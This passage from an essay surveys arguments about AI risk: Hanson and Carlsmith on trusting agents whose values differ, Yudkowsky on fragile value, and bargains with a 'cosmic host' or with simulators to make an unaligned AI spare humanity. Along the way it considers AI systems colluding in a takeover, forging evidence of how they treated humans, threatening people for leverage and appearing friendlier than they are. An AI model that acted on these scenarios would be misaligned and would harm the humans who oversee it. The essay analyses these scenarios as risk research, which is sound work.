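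The argument depends on step 2. Carlsmith first observes that it is reasonable to fear some differences. If Bob likes murder and you don't, you can try to keep Bob from gaining power without being a bigot, though people have often mistaken harmless differences for dangerous ones. Hanson expects AI systems to resemble us because developers will design them for human jobs, and he expects the law to restrain them as it restrains us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't argued enough for either claim. A system could do a human job well without sharing human values, and laws that protect people may stop working once AI systems hold most of the power needed to enforce them.

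One reader thought this missed another part of Hanson's case, that AI systems won't form a single side. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else in a fight, but they never try, because being clever gives them no common cause. AI systems planning a revolt would also have to tell other systems, and any of those might report it. If a plot needs 100 systems and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the plot has about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of staying secret. But if the systems are copies of one model and all decide alike, the chance is 95%. A second reader replied that the argument assumes many of the systems are reliably on our side. If none are, it may make little difference to us whether they are united.

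Carlsmith takes the point about future humans more seriously. Suppose that without AI, human values would drift until our descendants' world seemed worthless to us. Refusing to build AI would then be less safe than it looks. Let L be the loss of a future we would value, and d the probability that drift causes this loss anyway. Refusing costs D = dL, so it is the better choice only when

p > (G + dL)/(G + L).

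If L is 99G, a d of 30% raises the threshold from 1% to 30.7%. This helps Hanson's argument a great deal if we are mainly worried about the distant future, but hardly at all if L is the death of everyone now alive, because a slow change in our descendants' values wouldn't kill us.

We could also respond to drift by trying to control our descendants more, instead of fearing AI less. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith answers that almost everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. Even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that nobody had stopped us from creating them. A better test is whether the Greeks would approve of our values if they could think them over. If good arguments would have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own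 standards.

Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he thinks reason has had only a modest influence on how values change. He seems to need to claim both that the Greeks would be horrified by us and that we should copy their restraint. Carlsmith is still uneasy about controlling what future people value, and thinks those who want to control AI's values should share some of that unease.

### Small differences and total power

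Carlsmith calls the outlook behind much of the pessimism about AI "deep atheism." People who hold it distrust not only God but also nature and intelligence, since neither of these guarantees anything good. In *An even deeper atheism*, he asks where this distrust should stop. Yudkowsky believes human value is fragile, so a future missing just one of its components could be worthless. For example, if the beings in charge never got bored, they might repeat a single perfect experience forever.

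The danger is supposed to arise when values are taken to extremes. Two agents can agree about nearly every ordinary choice but disagree about the best possible universe, which only a very powerful agent could try to create. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's comparison with train lines around San Francisco that share a track for several stops and then end far apart. A utilitarian and a religious believer both approve of giving to charity, but with unlimited power, the utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believer might have everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

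The argument applies to humans as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or pleasant illusions, and Yudkowsky thinks such a future would have lost everything of value. If they still felt the same after careful reflection, giving them control of the universe would be about as bad, by Yudkowsky's standards, as giving it to an AI that makes paperclips. Even two utilitarians with slightly different definitions of pleasure might each ruin the universe by the other's standards. You couldn't trust your future self either, since a book or a love affair might change your values a little. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and says Yudkowsky doesn't either, but thinks Yudkowsky's premises lead towards it.

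The harm from a small difference in values depends on the kind of difference. Suppose Alice values each unit of art at 51 and each unit of science at 49, and Bob has these values reversed. If Bob ruled the universe, he would devote everything to science. Alice would get 49 from each unit of resources instead of 51, a loss of about 4%. But if she thinks a world without art is worthless, she would lose everything. The argument holds only if differences of the second kind are common. Carlsmith cites Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special, since each removes a whole component of value.

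### What follows for powerful humans

The argument need not lead us to distrust everybody if humans share more than it assumes. They have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, and might come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Many people also mostly want things for themselves and their families, and these wants conflict. Perhaps selfish wants are easily satisfied and leave plenty for others, but then an AI's wants might be easily satisfied too. He still thinks a great many humans, given total power, would do far better than an AI that makes paperclips. That doesn't make it safe to pick a ruler at random, given the survey in which over a tenth of respondents in several countries seemed to want to create a hell.

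Another response is that nobody should have such power. We don't know what our neighbours would do as all-powerful dictators, and society is partly arranged to prevent anyone from becoming one. On this view, the agent's motives matter less, because we should refuse total power even to someone whose values we know and mostly like.

Human rulers have rarely had power that nobody could undo, since they die and depend on other people's cooperation. But Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, warns that AI could censor dissent automatically and detect lies, which might permanently entrench a single ideology. Harm from a human regime would then also be irreversible, so the precautionary argument would apply to people seeking that kind of control as well as to machines.

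Hanson thinks law and competition, more than goodwill, keep the peace among people, companies and states. Carlsmith agrees that the balance of power matters a great deal but doesn't think dividing power is enough, since AI systems could share it among themselves and leave humans out. People with good values need enough force to protect themselves, but they don't need to control everything.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that if every powerful newcomer with different values makes us worse off, then so does ordinary population growth. Going from 800 million people to eight billion reduces each person's share of power by 90%, but the reader doubted that anyone would be better off in the smaller world. The reader also wasn't worried by a world of 80 billion agents with roughly human abilities, 90% of them AI systems, unless the AI systems were warlike or united against us. This is a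 good objection to fearing agents merely because their values differ from ours, but it doesn't affect the precautionary argument, because that argument requires a power gap and no newborn child can decide everyone else's fate.

The three responses lead to different policies:

| If this is right | Powerful humans | Powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Most humans' values are close enough | Trust them with great power, after screening | Refuse it power until we know its values are close to ours |
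| Nobody should have total power | Refuse it to everyone | Refuse it, even if we know the AI's goals |
| Law and divided power matter most | Limit and divide their power | Allow AI systems some power while others can still resist them |

### Gentleness and a bear

In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Carlsmith (2024) regrets that people discuss AI mainly as a tool or a competitor, when an unfamiliar mind may also be a fellow creature that deserves curiosity and respect. He admires *My Octopus Teacher*, a documentary in which the filmmaker Craig Foster dives off South Africa every day to visit an octopus. She is wary at first, but eventually reaches out and touches his hand.

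Foster had little to fear from her. Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist, spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, where he petted and talked to them. He refused to use bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. One of the men who cleaned up the site said Treadwell had acted as if the bears were people in costumes. Surviving the earlier summers was weak evidence that he was safe, since someone with a 20% risk of death each summer still has about a 7% chance of surviving twelve.

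Carlsmith expects AI systems to seem more human than they are, because developers train them to seem human and the systems may have their own reasons to seem friendlier than they are. But a dangerous agent can still have feelings that matter, as an enemy soldier does. In the last essay of the series, Carlsmith says he hoped the image of the bear would remind readers of the harm that misplaced trust can do.

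Gentleness and precaution conflict less than Treadwell seems to have believed. A fence would have protected him without doing the bears any serious harm. Similarly, people can treat AI systems with care while remaining able to overrule them, and without giving them power over everyone. Gentleness and precaution conflict only when the precaution is itself a serious harm, such as permanently switching off a conscious system.

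### A superintelligence with something to fear

A superintelligence that had taken over the Earth might still be weak compared with other agents. Bostrom thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more agents whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They could be simulators, gods, or old civilizations in a very large or infinite universe. He argues that we have moral and practical reasons to respect any norms they have, and to build an AI that does so too.

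Some people hope that such agents would give even an AI with no concern for humans a reason to spare us. Their argument puts the AI in the position that humans occupy in the precautionary argument:

1. The AI can't rule out stronger agents that it hasn't detected.
2. Those agents may find out how it treated its makers.
3. They are more likely to reward mercy or punish killing than the reverse.
4. Sparing humans costs very little, and killing them is irreversible.
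5. So the AI should spare them.

The claim about what the AI would lose is fairly plausible and resembles the estimate by Soares's commenter. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that the main loss would be a delay, probably of less than a month, in the AI's industrial expansion.

Let c be this cost as a share of the AI's eventual resources, and B the share it could gain or lose by its treatment of us. Let e be the probability that stronger agents find out and act on what they learn, r the probability that such agents favour mercy, and k the probability that they favour killing. Mercy pays if

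e(r − k)B > c.

If c is one billionth, e is 1% and B is 10%, then r has to exceed k by only one in a million. As with the test for a simulation, the result depends almost entirely on which way the observers lean.

This argument avoids one problem with relying on an AI's slight concern for us. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* pointed out that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents always buys peaches, rather than buying apples 1% of the time. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, and an AI that cared about us only slightly might always prefer the galaxy. Observers could instead reward the AI with whatever it wants most.

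Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, suggests how humans could become those observers. He proposes that if we build a safe superintelligence, we should later simulate many societies that are about to create AI, convincingly enough that a young AI inside can't tell it is in a simulation. An AI that takes over its simulated world but leaves the humans alone would get ten real planets, while one that harms them would get, at best, a computer to run on.

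An AI that has really taken over the Earth would then have to wonder whether it was in one of these simulations. If it shows mercy, it gains ten planets with probability s, the chance that it is in a simulation, and loses one planet with probability 1 − s. Its expected gain is larger than its expected loss if 10s > 1 − s, which means s must be above 1/11, or about 9%.

Nate Soares has raised several doubts about such bargains. Civilizations like ours that succeed may be far too rare to compensate AIs on behalf of all those that fail. If success required 75 quantum coin tosses to all go the right way, only about one attempt in 38 billion trillion would succeed. Survivors might also not know what the AI wants, or might prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi doubts that our failure is so close to certain, and promises to honor the bargain from his own share if he lives to see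 such a future. Planets would also be useful to an AI with almost any goal. But the AI would have to trust a promise it can't check from people it has never met, much as a believer has to trust God's promise of an afterlife.

The argument also works only as long as the AI stays uncertain. In a discussion of *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, a reader wrote from the perspective of an indifferent AI that it would probably keep humans around until it knew they weren't useful. Matolcsi therefore asks the AI to change its code so that it can never harm humans, and to do so before it is clever enough to tell whether it is in a simulation.

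### Would the observers want mercy?

The third step is the weakest. Simulators might be looking for ruthless agents, and a civilization of AI systems that killed their own makers might distrust an AI that didn't. Bostrom finds it unclear whether the host would want us to succeed in giving AI our values. If the host consists mostly of AI systems that escaped the control of human-like makers, and such systems usually end up with the same goal, the host might welcome another such system. If they end up with competing goals and want unlimited resources, it might prefer that we keep our AI under control.

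*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) lists five assumptions behind Bostrom's idea. Advanced civilizations have to be rational, able to coordinate, and concerned about the universe at large. Their preferences also have to give us reasons to act and be discoverable by a superintelligence. If each assumption had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 3%. Other civilizations might be indifferent, hiding from enemies, or dormant until the universe cools and computing becomes more efficient. Some might think it wrong to influence anyone else.

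These possibilities reduce e, which doesn't matter much when c is a billionth. It matters more if r and k are equal, because there is then nothing to gain from mercy. Observers who care how AI systems treat one another might take no interest in humans. They might also be unable to verify how the AI had treated us. If it could kill us and forge the evidence, observers who expected forgery would have no reason to reward mercy. Humans could also raise c by threatening to build a rival AI.

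Killing is irreversible, which still favours mercy somewhat. An AI that spares us can change its mind later, so it has a reason to wait if it expects to learn what the observers want. But that reason lasts only until the AI has learned enough.

Even if the argument succeeds, it wouldn't prevent many of the deaths. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, with a 25% chance of human extinction. A very small incentive wouldn't stop killings that helped the takeover succeed. Survivors might live in shelters while the AI boiled the oceans. Outside agents who cared about humans could also make things worse, because the AI might threaten to hurt humans to get something from those agents.

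### Warning the neighbours

The case for silence towards extraterrestrials assumes we have something to protect by staying hidden. If a hostile AI is about to take over the Earth and spread through space, hiding won't work for long. Some people therefore propose broadcasting a warning that future signals from Earth may be dangerous and that nobody should run any program in those signals. The message would also ask listeners to treat an AI better if it had spared its makers. An AI considering a takeover would then expect to expand more slowly and to gain less from killing us.

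This weakens the case for silence only in proportion to how likely we think such a disaster is. If the chance is 10%, silence keeps about 90% of whatever protection it offers, and if the chance is 90%, it keeps about 10%. The warning might also achieve little. Both the warning and the AI's signals would travel at the speed of light, so a warning sent ten years before those signals would give listeners ten years' notice, however far away they are. A civilization advanced enough to frighten a superintelligence may already know not to run programs sent by strangers. If we later built a safe AI, listeners who had believed our warning would also have reason to distrust its messages.
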